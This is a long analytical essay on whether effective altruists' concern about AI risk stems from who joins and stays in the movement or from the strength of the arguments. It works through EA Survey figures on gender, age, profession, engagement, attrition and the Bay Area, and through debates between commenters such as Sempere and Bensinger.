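
There is reason to think that effective altruism keeps many of its doubters. A member who finds the case for AI risk weak can keep donating to malaria charities and talking to friends who do the same, and global health is still rated about as highly as AI. Someone with the same doubts at an AI safety organisation has much less reason to stay. Agreement in the wider movement is therefore better evidence for the argument than agreement among AI safety researchers, if we set aside what the researchers know.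 But this applies mainly to people who were already members when they heard the argument. Those who first meet effective altruism through AI, and find the case unconvincing, may never join.

### Replies to Sempere

Rob Bensinger made many of the objections in the comments on Sempere's essay. He then worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to warn about AI risk. Bensinger first argued that some selection affects every widespread claim. People probably assert sentences of twelve syllables slightly less often than sentences of eleven, but nobody concludes from this that they can't judge whether the longer ones are true. Bensinger thought that when people have argued over a question for decades, the right response to selection is usually to spend a few more minutes looking for the other side's best points.

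This is right about selection in general, but the forecasters were making a claim about the size of its effect. They placed AI risk on a spectrum from evolutionary biology to crank theories, in the range where selection is "a significant consideration". Searching for longer also doesn't help if nobody has stayed to develop the best objection.

Bensinger also pointed out that we would expect a surplus of arguments for AI risk if the arguments were correct, since people accept and repeat correct arguments. The forecaster who drew the comparison with apologists had already conceded this, recalling the large collections of rebuttals that defenders of evolution built up against creationists. Since both accounts predict the surplus, it can't count against AI risk or for much in its favour.

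The two disagreed most sharply about whether the skeptics' side has been heard. Bensinger noted that the debate is old and has drawn public criticism throughout. He argued that even if advocates put in ten times the effort, this matters less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, because few important points remain to be found. Sempere answered that nobody is paid by a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". Bensinger cited a list of reasons for worrying less that he had published in 2018, and another commenter replied that one such post counts for little beside everything else MIRI has written.

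Some people now argue the sceptical side at length, including Barnett and David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. Thorstad writes a blog critical of effective altruism and argues, for example on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, that its members overestimate existential risks. These few critics put in less total effort than the advocates, but if there were a simple and decisive objection to the case for AI risk, a handful of able people working for years would have a good chance of finding it. Their work does less to rule out the possibility that smaller objections, each lowering the probability somewhat, will slowly accumulate.

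Bensinger also warned that Sempere's reasoning could leave worried people unable to persuade a reader. If they give mostly arguments for worry, the reader discounts those arguments as one-sided, and if they give as many on each side, the reader decides that they aren't really worried. Sempere replied that he would still respond to experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments, and that he mainly discounted weak or vague arguments. By that standard, selection effects should concern us less as the case for AI risk comes to rely on experiments with actual systems.

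A commenter who worked at 80,000 Hours thought that many people had already made this correction. They found the arguments for high risk persuasive, gave them less weight because of worries like Sempere's, and estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe this century. Another reader objected that 5% seemed to be a stand-in for "can't rule it out", and asked why hardly anyone settled on 0.1%.

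Finally, Bensinger argued that the strongest pressures are against believing in AI risk. Machine learning researchers far outnumber people who work on existential risk, outsiders naturally defer to them as experts, and they have financial and social reasons to deny that their field is dangerous. MIRI was founded to speed up AI, and by Bensinger's account it lost its first big donor, Peter Thiel, after becoming too gloomy for him. These are good reasons to doubt that money created the original worry. They are weaker evidence that the sceptical case has been fully argued, because Bensinger also thought that most machine learning researchers would rather not discuss the subject at all.

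## The view that reasons and relevant knowledge explain the concern

People who defend the movement's concern about AI can accept that its members are unusual. They can say that members worry because the case for worrying is good, and that some of the traits that make members unusual also help them see this.

Ryan Carey, in his 2015 reply to Matthews, complained that critics dismissed people who worried about AI as uninformed if they weren't computer scientists, and as promoting their own field if they were. Carey thought the group was a mixture of both, and described three of the best known. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had set out to build an AI and switched to making AI safe. Nick Bostrom came to the subject from philosophy and avoided science fiction so that it wouldn't bias him. Stuart Russell was already a professor of AI when he began to take Yudkowsky's worry seriously, during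 a sabbatical. Carey thought these three looked more like people overcoming a bias than giving in to one.

Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) describes how skeptics kept changing their standard for whose concern counted. The blog's author recalls that around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone but "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and several Oxford philosophers said they were worried, people objected instead that no real experts in the field agreed.

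A critic who rejects AI researchers as self-interested and everyone else as ignorant has rejected everyone, so we can't learn much from the dismissal. Critics could instead ask, for example, whether AI researchers who never joined the movement and earn nothing from safety work are worried too. Carey picked his three examples from people who ended up worried, so an AI professor who spent a sabbatical on the question and then went back to ordinary research would not have been on the list. The examples do count against the charge of self-interest, since Yudkowsky and Russell both came to fear a technology they had wanted to advance.

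### Noticing a danger early

Suppose the structural engineers in a town are more worried about a bridge than the other residents are. If the bridge is unsafe, 60% of engineers will worry, and if it is sound, 10% will. The other residents don't know what to look for, so 12% of them will worry if it is unsafe and 10% if it is sound. An engineer's worry has a likelihood ratio of 6, while another resident's has a ratio of 1.2. Reweighting the engineers' answers to match the town's mix of jobs would lower the average level of worry but throw away most of the information.

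Now suppose the worried people belong to a club for the anxious, where 60% of members worry if the bridge is unsafe and 50% worry if it is sound. A member's worry then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, no better than that of a random person. But if the bridge is unsafe, the club and the engineers will be equally worried, so a poll about this bridge couldn't distinguish the two groups. One would have to look at how they had judged other bridges. To make their case, the critics need to identify a trait that, like the club's anxiety, raises concern whether or not the danger is real.

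Some evidence suggests that technical people saw this danger early. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) argue that the risk comes from deploying, perhaps irreversibly, a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. They point out that the mathematician Norbert Wiener stated the problem clearly in 1960, half a century before effective altruism took shape, so recruitment into the movement can't explain his concern. Wiener is only one case, though, and people with technical knowledge still disagreed in 2016, when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the concern.

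Expertise alone also doesn't easily explain who worried first. *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* was written by someone who was studying genetics and economics when they first became worried. If computer scientists were indeed slower to worry, the people who knew most about existing AI systems were not the first to notice. The early worriers may have shared a willingness to follow an abstract argument about systems nobody had built, more than any particular knowledge. That willingness could have worked like the engineers' training or like the club's anxiety.

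### The ideas that go with a high rating

The general statements in the EA Survey don't mention AI risk, but responses to them give some evidence of how members think. The table shows the 2022 responses to five of these statements and whether agreement with each was associated with higher or lower ratings of AI.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Disagreed | Rating of AI risk among those who agreed |
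|---|---|---|---|
| I'm comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact work | 66% | 19% | higher |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good | 46% | 37% | higher |
| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if I may then have no impact | 37% | 41% | higher |
| Most expected future value lies in digital minds or other nonbiological beings | 27% | 43% | higher |
| The movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% | lower (reported for 2024) |

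Pairwise correlations among the first four ranged from 0.21 to 0.47, and the link between the four and AI ratings held in both 2022 and 2024.

One would expect these patterns if members reason from their principles to their priorities. Someone who is risk-neutral and cares about distant generations has reason to fund a project with a small chance of preventing extinction, while someone who wants to be sure of doing some good has reason to buy bednets.

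But longtermism alone should raise ratings of engineered pandemics about as much as ratings of AI, and its link with biosecurity was much weaker. David Moss, one of the survey's authors, suggests a reason in the comments on *EA Survey*. He thinks the split between the two groups of causes has more to do with what people think we can know than with how much they care about the future. Comfort with low-probability work predicted a preference for long-term causes about as well as longtermism did. In unpublished research on the general public, his team similarly found that doubts that anyone can influence the far future mattered more than indifference to future generations.

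The longtermist statement is also a strong claim, so people can reject it and still care a good deal about the future. Carey relayed an argument of Yudkowsky's that even slight concern for each future generation adds up. If each of the next twelve generations were as large as ours and mattered a tenth as much, together they would matter 1.2 times as much as everyone now alive.

In 2022, men agreed more than other respondents with the first four statements in the table, after the analysts controlled for age, engagement and several other traits. Agreement with these ideas could therefore partly explain any tendency of men to rate AI higher. If so, the numbers of men and women would be a poor guide to the cause of the concern.

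This helps the defenders less than it may seem to, because the movement also selects for values. A movement that introduces itself by talking about expected value will attract people who already like to think that way. The critics can therefore replace gender with risk neutrality in their argument. But selection for values gives an outsider reason to discount the members' priorities, not their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

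The statement about experts is different because it concerns whom to believe. Only people who don't wait for mainstream agreement can notice a danger before the mainstream does, but they will also sometimes hold on to a theory that the experts were right to reject. A group that selects for this kind of independence will probably do both more often.

Members may also learn these ideas after they join. Highly engaged respondents agreed more with the first four statements and less with deference, which could mean that people who already think this way get more involved or that people come to think this way as they get involved. The survey doesn't record what anyone believed beforehand.

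The closest evidence comes from the supplementary survey of winter 2023–24, which asked what had drawn people to the movement. Most respondents said that its philosophical ideas had mattered more than the specific causes it works on. They were more divided on whether they would have joined a movement that did little about the causes they cared about most at the time. About 57% thought it at least probable that they would have, and 31.5% thought it more likely that they wouldn't. The 31.5% is not the share who joined because of AI, since respondents could have had other causes in mind, such as malaria. If people can judge what they would have done in a hypothetical movement, the answers suggest that most members were selected for their values rather than their beliefs.

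### Members who changed their minds

If most people joined for the ideas, many should have changed their priorities later as they worked through the arguments. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered a question about this said the cause area they most prioritized had changed. Of those who had changed, 57% had moved away from global poverty. When they had to pick one broad cause, 54% now chose the long-term future, which includes AI.

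Together, these figures mean that about 23% of everyone who answered had changed cause and now favoured the long-term future. Rethink Charity also found that 55% of those who chose the long-term future had started with a different priority, whereas 84% of those who chose global poverty had never changed. A few of the 55% may have moved between two long-term causes, such as from pandemics to AI. Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement simply attracts people who are already worried. The evidence for AI itself is weaker. AI was the most common new priority among people who had started with global poverty or animal welfare, but most of them had switched to other causes.

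All this depends on memory. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they really were, which would hide some changes. Others may exaggerate a change because it makes a better story.

The figures also leave out everyone who quit. Suppose 100 people join because of global poverty. Over the next few years, 30 come to favour the long-term future, 40 still favour global poverty work, and 30 leave because they are tired of hearing about AI. A survey of those who remain would find that 43% had been persuaded, although only 30% of the original group had.

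An earlier study, *Have EA priorities changed over time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017), avoids the first problem. It matched the answers of 184 people who took the survey in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from that level. For global poverty, 9 moved up and 17 moved down. So some members did change their minds, and those who answered both surveys moved towards AI about five times as often as away from it. But the 184 were only about a tenth of the people who answered in 2015. If members who became less concerned about AI were also more likely to stop answering, the true ratio would be lower by an unknown amount.

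Members disagree about whether more people came round to longtermism or left because of it. In the comments on *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, a 2020 post from 80,000 Hours, one participant knew far more people who had come round than had left. Another had the opposite impression. A third said they might look to an outsider as if they had adopted longtermism, but they were still agnostic and had put the community's preferences above their own. This commenter thought some others might feel they had to appear longtermist to keep their access to the community.

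That comment relates to a weakness in the argument from changed minds. A member can be persuaded by a good argument, by friends, or by where the jobs are, and the surveys don't distinguish between these causes. A reader of the 2022 results pointed out that Open Philanthropy supplied 72% of the money for building the movement and that most of it went to longtermist work. Moss doubted that influence rises in proportion to funding, but guessed that much of the pull towards longtermist causes came from the support of the movement's elites. The shift in opinion towards AI is therefore good evidence that selection on belief isn't the whole explanation, but much weaker evidence that reasons explain the concern.

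### Matthews's change of mind

In his April 2026 essay, Matthews explains why he was wrong about AI in 2015. He assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He also disliked anything that seemed like futurism, a bias he thinks much of academia shares.

His retraction is fairly narrow. He says his error was dismissing the idea that AI could soon transform society, not failing to adopt a particular estimate of its dangers. The people he met in 2015 disagreed on those estimates anyway. He doesn't mention his old claim that a lack of diversity had given the movement intellectual blinders. He no longer thinks the interest in AI was a mistake, which undercuts part of that claim, but the essay leaves open whether a more diverse movement would have been less interested. He credits the people who got it right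 with a shared openness to strange possibilities, which is a trait a movement could select for.

Matthews also now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, and says so in the essay. That is a reason to discount his praise for the community somewhat, though readers can check the predictions he cites.

Past forecasts from the effective altruist community are the closest thing to a track record of its judgment about AI. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of this community, forecast how AI would develop in 2025. By Matthews's account they did very well, and their main mistake was to underestimate AI companies' revenue by a wide margin. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of $520 billion in AI investment for 2026 also looked likely to be too low, with spending on course for $650–700 billion. If these forecasters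 were merely prone to exaggerate AI, their errors should have been overestimates. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, judges a set of forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo made in August 2021 to be "frighteningly accurate".

Matthews and Collier both chose which forecasters to review, and people rarely revisit forgotten predictions. Matthews mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. A fair score would cover everyone in the community who made a forecast. The successful forecasts were about how fast AI would improve and how much money it would attract. Someone could be right about both and still overestimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, so the record supports the members' judgement about the technology much more than about the danger.

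Agreeing with effective altruists, at least about the technology, now takes less willingness to speculate. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) has some sympathy for people who distrust long chains of argument and want clear trends before they believe in a transformation. He says that five or ten years ago this caution may have favoured the view that human-level AI was far off, but he is no longer sure that it does.

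## Whether gender, age and ethnicity predict concern among members

If effective altruists worry about AI because of the kind of people they are, different kinds of members should worry to different degrees. Analysts of the EA Survey have compared men and women in every wave since 2018, and have looked at age and ethnicity in some of them. The most striking difference is in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, where 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women said that AI should be the top priority.

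Later waves have produced nothing so stark, partly because the analysts kept changing what they measured.

| Year | Outcome | Gender | Age and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | choosing AI as the top priority | men much more likely | younger people more likely |
| 2019 | rating of AI, and choice of one broad cause | men higher on AI | not among the largest effects |
| 2020 | average rating of long-term causes | no gap among the highly engaged | not in the model |
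| 2022 | long-term rating minus near-term rating | men higher | younger people higher, white people slightly higher |
| 2024 | rating of each cause separately | gaps on climate change and mental health | small beside engagement |

### The results year by year

In 2018, global poverty was the most common top priority among both men and women. They differed on AI and on climate change, which was the top priority of 15.7% of women and 7.9% of men. The analysts then ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates how one trait is related to an answer among people who are alike on the other traits in the model. These included diet, membership of online groups, and how and when people became involved. Women still appeared less likely than men to choose AI. Younger respondents chose AI more often than older ones, who leaned towards climate change. Rethink Priorities warns against treating the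 raw gap as an effect of gender, since men and women in the sample may differ in other ways.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* again found that men rated AI higher than women did. It also asked people to choose one of five broad causes. Men leaned towards the long-term future, while global poverty was the most common choice among women. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small. A footnote from Rethink Charity gives a chi-squared statistic of 14.65, which with about 2,000 respondents implies an association of roughly 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

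The 2019 regression supports the same conclusion. The analysts listed only effects that roughly doubled or halved the odds of a higher rating. Being male was listed for climate change, which men were 1.9 times less likely to prioritise, but not for AI, so any effect of gender on AI ratings was presumably smaller or too uncertain to report. In the raw 2018 figures, men's odds of putting AI first were nearly three times women's. The two years used different outcomes, but the contrast suggests that part of the gap is explained by other variables in the model, such as membership of LessWrong. This only partly answers the critics, since a movement with fewer men might still worry less if men worry more because more of them read LessWrong.

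In 2020 Rethink Priorities averaged each respondent's ratings of AI and other long-term causes, and modelled that average using only gender and engagement. Among highly engaged respondents, men and other respondents gave long-term causes similar ratings. Men rated near-term causes lower than other respondents did at every level of engagement. The long-term average included pandemics and nuclear war, so it could hide a gender gap on AI itself among the highly engaged.

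The 2020 data allow another rough check, because some of the channels that led people to the questionnaire brought in many more men than other channels did. The table uses Rethink Priorities' figures for four of these channels.

| Channel | Men | Average engagement (1–5) | Ranked a long-term cause at least as high as any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link someone shared | 59% | 3.5 | 48% |
| Local groups | 63% | 3.6 | 51% |
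| Email to earlier respondents | 83% | 3.6 | 49% |
| LessWrong and a related Reddit forum | 84% | 2.6 | 46% |

If a higher share of men made a group more likely to prioritize long-term causes, the bottom two rows would have the highest figures in the last column, but they don't. Low engagement might explain this for LessWrong, but not for the people who came by email, who were about as engaged as those in the first two rows. A difference of about 20 points in the share of men made no visible difference to support for long-term causes. However, a pattern across groups may not hold for individuals, and people who prioritize a long-term cause may not mean AI.

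The 2022 analysis in *EA Survey* gives the critics their broadest support. Being male, being white and being younger were each associated with favouring long-term over near-term causes, after the analysts controlled for engagement, year of joining, student status and living in the United States. However, the analysts measured this preference by subtracting each person's average rating of global poverty and mental health from their average rating of AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. A man who averages 3.5 on the existential risks and 3 on the other causes would therefore score 0.5, while a woman who averages 3.5 on both would score zero, even if they were equally concerned about AI.

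This seems to be at least part of what happened. Both near-term causes got lower ratings from men and slightly lower ratings from white respondents. Age is the only one of the three characteristics for which the analysis also describes a difference on the long-term causes, which older respondents rated lower. The 2022 results for gender and ethnicity may therefore reflect attitudes to poverty and mental health more than attitudes to AI.

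The ethnicity result is also crude, because the model compares white respondents with everyone else, a group whose members have little in common. The sample is too small to divide that group properly. For instance, only 34 Black respondents answered the question about satisfaction with the community in *EA Survey 2022*.

The 2024 analysis returned to separate ratings for each cause. Engagement was by far the strongest predictor of these ratings, and Ballan describes the effects of demographics as small in comparison. Women and non-binary respondents rated climate change and mental health higher than men did. The published highlights include AI among the causes that highly engaged people rated higher, but don't mention a gender difference on it. When respondents divided a budget between causes, men gave slightly more to longtermist ones. These results suggest that any gender gap on AI was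 small among people with the same level of engagement. They don't establish that the gap has shrunk since 2018, because the 2018 figures counted only top-priority choices and weren't adjusted for engagement.

### How much of the disagreement these traits explain

Even models that included every available trait predicted little about who would favour which cause. The best 2018 model had a pseudo R² of 0.17, where 0 would mean that it did no better than a model giving everyone the same chance of choosing each cause, and 1 would mean that it predicted every choice perfectly. In 2019 the models accounted for 2–11% of the variance in ratings of single causes and about 15% in the choice of one broad cause. Gender, age and ethnicity must account for less than these totals, since the models also included diet, group membership and route of entry.

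Most disagreement about causes is between members who report similar backgrounds on the survey. Two men of the same age who joined in the same year and belong to the same groups will often rate AI differently.

On its own, gender accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in who put AI first in 2018, even though men chose it more than twice as often as women. Most respondents of both genders chose something else (77% of men and 91% of women), so the best guess for any respondent is that they didn't put AI first, whether or not their gender is known. That guess would be right about 81% of the time. Men were about 70% of the two groups together, so the variance between the groups is 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.133², or 0.0037, out of a total variance of 0.186 × 0.814, or 0.151.

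The figures could also be low because the model was too simple, for example if gender mattered only for people of a certain age or country. In 2024 the analysts tried a more flexible method that can detect such combinations, and it predicted ratings no better than the simple one. The remaining disagreement must come from things the demographic questions don't cover, such as values, knowledge or the arguments people have come across, and from some careless answers.

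### Evening out the numbers of men and women

Low explained variance doesn't by itself show that composition is unimportant, because a modest gap can still move an average if the membership is lopsided enough. Reweighting shows by how much. The demographic part of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* puts the sample at 67% men and 29% women. The share of these two groups who made AI the top priority was therefore

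(67 × 22.6% + 29 × 9.3%) ÷ 96 = 18.6%.

With equal numbers of men and women it would have been

(22.6% + 9.3%) ÷ 2 = 16.0%.

An even split between men and women would thus have lowered the share putting AI first by 2.6 percentage points, or about a seventh. In a movement made up entirely of women, 9.3% would still have put AI first, half the actual figure.

The publications for later years don't give the shares of men and women who put AI first, so an estimate for 2024 needs an assumption about the gap between them. Overall, 35% of respondents gave AI the top rating that year, and men were about 72% of the men and women in the sample. If the gap was still 13.3 points, an even split of men and women would lower the 35% to about 32%. If men were instead still 2.4 times as likely as women to give the top rating, about 42% of men and 17% of women did so, and an even split would lower the overall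 figure to 29.5%, which is still most of the 35%.

Ethnicity could add to this. If white respondents were also 13 points more likely than others to give AI the top rating, cutting their share from 75% to 50% would take off about another three points. A 13-point gap is probably too large, given how slight the 2022 association was.

The survey may somewhat overstate the share of men among members. Of the 2020 respondents who refused to be contacted for the next survey, 60% were men, compared with 73–75% of the rest, and people who never answer may resemble those who refused. With 60% men and 40% women, the 2018 figure would have been 17.3% instead of 18.6%.

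Changes in members' gender, age and ethnicity are an even worse explanation for the growth in concern. The share of men was about the same in 2024 as in 2018. The median respondent was three years older and the share of white respondents had fallen by eight points, and both changes should have reduced concern if the associations from 2018 and 2022 are real. Yet the share giving AI the top rating rose from roughly 19% to 35%. Part of that rise may come from wording, since the 2018 form asked people to pick only one top priority (16% picked several anyway), but AI's average rating on the full scale also rose.

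Like any reweighting, these estimates assume that women who haven't joined would answer like those who have.

### Traits that nearly every member shares

A more serious limitation is range restriction, which can hide the effect of a trait that nearly all members share. Suppose 10,000 people hear about effective altruism and 2,000 of them are open to speculative arguments. Of these 2,000, 40% would make AI a top priority, compared with only 5% of the other 8,000. The movement recruits 1,000 people for their openness, regardless of their views on AI, and another 40 who aren't open also join.

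| | Everyone who heard | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Open to speculative arguments | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 960 of 1,000 (96%) |
| Make AI a top priority | 1,200 (12%) | 386 (38.6%) |
| Variance in concern that openness explains | 19% | 2% |
| Correlation of openness with concern | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Members are more than three times as likely to be concerned as the population they came from, entirely because of openness. But almost all members are open, so in data on members alone, openness would explain only 2% of the variance in concern, and an analyst might conclude that it hardly matters. Reweighting by openness would in principive bring the average back to 12%, but the result would depend on the answers of the 40 members who are not open, of whom two would be concerned. One more or one fewer would move the estimate for the whole "not open" group by 2.5 points. Reweighting is also impossible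 for any trait the survey didn't ask about.

The 2–17% figures are evidence against the idea that differences in gender, age or group membership explain most of the disagreement among members. They don't rule out selection effects, because they show very little about how far a shared taste or outlook sets members apart from everyone else.

This problem affects gender less than it would affect openness, because hundreds of women answer each survey. It affects age more, since four fifths of respondents in 2020 were between 21 and 40, according to Rethink Priorities. The finding that younger members give AI risk higher priority therefore mostly compares people in their twenties with people in their thirties, and is little help in predicting how a movement full of sixty-year-olds would view AI risk.

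Selection on a hidden trait can also make men and women inside the movement look more alike than they are outside it. Suppose that 30% of men and 15% of women are open to speculative arguments, and that concern depends only on openness, at the same rates as before. Outside the movement, 15.5% of men and about 10% of women would then make AI a top priority. If only open people join, 40% of both men and women inside the movement would do so. The similar ratings that highly engaged men and women gave in 2020 are therefore equally consistent with gender mattering little once people know the arguments and with the movement selecting men and women who share the same outlook.

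### Whether engagement is a cause or a result

Engagement predicts concern better than any demographic trait, and the analysts usually hold it constant when they estimate the effects of gender, age and ethnicity. Holding it constant is reasonable if engagement comes first and shapes what people believe, but concern about AI can also make people more engaged. Someone who becomes worried may go to a conference, apply for career advice and eventually take a job in AI safety. The survey's definitions, which Rethink Charity reproduces, count these steps as engagement. The fourth level mentions conferences and career coaching, while the fifth mentions leading a group or "working at an EA-aligned organization".

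A reader commenting on *EA Survey* argued that its engagement scale may class people who care about global health as less engaged even if they are just as committed, because they often have careers outside the movement or donate part of their salary. David Moss agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but replied that other signs of involvement also go with favouring long-term causes. Even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, which has historically been tied to global poverty, favoured these causes more than those who hadn't, so the wording of the scale can't be the whole explanation.

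Holding engagement constant can also hide how a movement's gender mix affects its overall level of concern. Suppose 60% of men who join become highly engaged but only 40% of women do, perhaps because men feel more at home. Suppose also that half of highly engaged people of either sex make AI a top priority, as do a fifth of the rest. Overall, 38% of men and 32% of women would then be concerned. A regression that holds engagement constant would show no gender gap, but a movement with more women would be less concerned unless it also became more welcoming to them. In 2022, men reported being slightly more satisfied with the community than other respondents and slightly more likely to stay.

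Leaving engagement out of the model also has a drawback, because the estimated gender gap then includes the effects of other differences between more and less engaged people. Reporting estimates with and without engagement would be more informative than reporting either alone.

The engagement gap could come from persuasion or from people drifting away. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to long-term causes, compared with 26% of the less engaged. If 26 of 100 newcomers favour long-term causes, the share among the highly engaged could reach 47% in two ways. All 100 could become highly engaged, with 21 of the other 74 changing their minds. Or nobody could change their mind, but all 26 become highly engaged along with only 29 of the others, while the remaining 45 lose interest, leaving 26 out of 55. A single survey would give the same result in both cases.

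There is some evidence for each history. In the 2019 survey, highly engaged respondents had roughly 1.9 times the odds of having changed their main cause since joining, as one would expect if involvement exposes people to persuasive arguments. But changing cause may instead have led them to become more involved. The survey gives conflicting evidence on whether young people are easier to persuade. Its main text reports that those who had changed cause were four years younger on average than those who hadn't, but a footnote reports a regression in which older respondents were more likely to have changed.

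*EA Survey 2022* found that people who favoured long-term over near-term causes were more likely to expect to remain in the movement (correlation 0.29). This held after adjustment for engagement, gender, age and several other traits. If people act on these expectations, doubters will leave faster and average concern will rise without anyone changing their mind. Ethnicity made no significant difference to whether people expected to stay.

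The answers about staying also give a rough idea of how fast this could happen. About 5% of respondents thought they would probably have left within three years, and another 11% put the chances at about even. In a group of 100 members, 65 of whom are concerned about AI, the concerned share would rise from 65% to 68% if five doubters left. It would reach 72% if five more doubters left from among those unsure about staying. These figures are too high, because some of those leaving would be worried about AI. However, people on their way out are less likely to fill in the survey, so the true number of departures was probably larger.

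## Whether profession, place and route of entry predict concern among members

Matthews complained about computer science majors, a narrower group than men or young people. If critics like him are right, members' professions should predict their concern about AI better than gender and age do. Where members live and how they found the movement could matter too, because both affect which arguments they hear and from whom.

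### Fields of study and jobs

In Rethink Charity's 2019 EA Survey, most of the 1,916 people who answered a question about their field of study had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Computer science and mathematics were the two most common subjects, while economics came third and philosophy fifth.

Rethink Charity's careers report for the same year covers 1,206 respondents who listed areas in which they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. Software engineering was the most common area (27.2%), followed by management (17.7%) and mathematics and statistics (16.7%). Only 8.5% had experience in machine learning, and 13 people (1%) had experience in technical AI safety. About half of those surveyed didn't answer the question. If they skipped it because they had no such experience, software engineers made up about 13% of everyone surveyed.

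For 2024, the survey team published career strategies instead of occupations. The most common were research (18.5%) and earning to give (15%), which means taking a well-paid job to donate part of the income.

None of the published EA Survey reports breaks down ratings of AI by occupation, so we don't know whether programmers in the movement worry more than teachers or nurses. *Analysis Details*, a supplement to the 2018 results, reports that adding a broad career variable, which separated earning to give from other kinds of work, didn't help to explain which causes people favoured. Certain academic disciplines did help, but they may have done so by predicting support for global poverty or climate change rather than concern about AI.

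Simple arithmetic limits how much programmers can explain. About 70% of respondents rated AI a 4 or a 5 in 2024. Suppose software engineers were still 27.2% of members and every one of them gave AI one of those ratings. The share among everyone else would then be

(70 − 27.2) ÷ 72.8 = 59%.

Even if all the software engineers left, at least 59% of the remaining members would still rate AI that highly. If engineers are only 13% of members, the minimum is about 66%. The same calculation isn't useful for technical education in general, because too many members have a technical education. If 60% of members studied a technical subject and all of them rated AI highly, the overall figure would be 70% even if only a quarter of the others did.

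Some evidence also suggests that the members keenest on AI are not especially likely to be programmers. In the 2019 data, highly engaged respondents and people who had worked at effective altruist organisations both rated AI higher than other members. Both groups had unusually many people with management and operations experience. Software engineering was most common among respondents with no interest in working for such organisations, at 35%, compared with 21% among those who hoped to. Many engineers were earning to give, which often means a job outside the movement and less contact with it. These comparisons are between groups, so the engineers within each group could still be its most worried members.

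### Who goes into AI safety work

People who had worked at effective altruist organisations might rate AI higher because the work changed their minds, or because people who already cared about AI applied for the jobs. Rethink Charity leaves both possibilities open. It also looked at 607 "candidates", who had applied to such organisations or planned to work at one but had never done so. Like those who had worked there, the candidates rated AI risk and research on choosing between causes highest. A salary from the movement can't explain the candidates' ratings, although hoping to earn one might.

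In early 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that men outnumbered women by almost 9 to 1 among the researchers and by about 2 to 1 among the effective altruists. Most of the researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30. About 55% of the researchers called themselves politically progressive, compared with about 80% of the effective altruists. The effective altruists also valued compassion more and liberty less than the researchers did.

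If the researchers had come from a pool with the same gender mix as the effective altruists, men would have entered the field at about 4.5 times the rate of women. Men's greater concern about AI probably doesn't explain all of this difference. In the 2018 EA Survey, which showed the widest gender gap, men outnumbered women by about 5.6 to 1 among members who made AI their top priority. Technical training may explain much of the rest, since 33% of the men and 10% of the women who answered the 2019 question on experience had worked or studied in software engineering. The comparison is rough because not all alignment researchers come from effective altruism.

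Applicants to MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research, show a similar pattern. Among the 719 who gave their gender when applying for the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes, interest in mechanistic interpretability leaned most heavily towards men, and interest in AI governance towards women. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network computes its answers, which takes a good deal of mathematics and programming. The applicants all cared enough about AI to apply, so the split has more to do with skills and tastes than with worry about AI.

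AI safety researchers are younger, more male and more technical than the members who consider AI a high priority, so critics who picture the movement through these researchers will misjudge who worries about AI. A member with a history degree, for example, may think AI is the world's most important problem but have no prospect of a job in technical research.

### The Bay Area and other hubs

The San Francisco Bay Area is home to much of the AI industry and many effective altruist organisations. In the 2017 survey, McCormick found that 62.7% of respondents there called AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. However, the Bay Area figure comes from only a few dozen people.

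The Bay Area had 3.7% of the sample, so the overall share was

(0.037 × 62.7%) + (0.963 × 44.6%) = 45.3%.

Without the Bay Area, the figure would have been 44.6%, about 0.7 points lower. The region had a larger share of the most committed members, with 9.6% of those who put AI first, but leaving it out would have lowered the share of members who put AI first only from about 16% to 15%.

A larger Bay Area community wouldn't change this much. In 2018 the region had 9% of respondents, its highest share in the figures given here. With the same 18-point gap, it would have added about 1.6 points to the overall share that year. The region's share of respondents fell to 6.3% in 2020, according to Rethink Priorities, and to 5.7% by 2024, when London had 6.7%. Concern about AI grew considerably over those years, so an influx of people from the Bay Area can't explain the growth.

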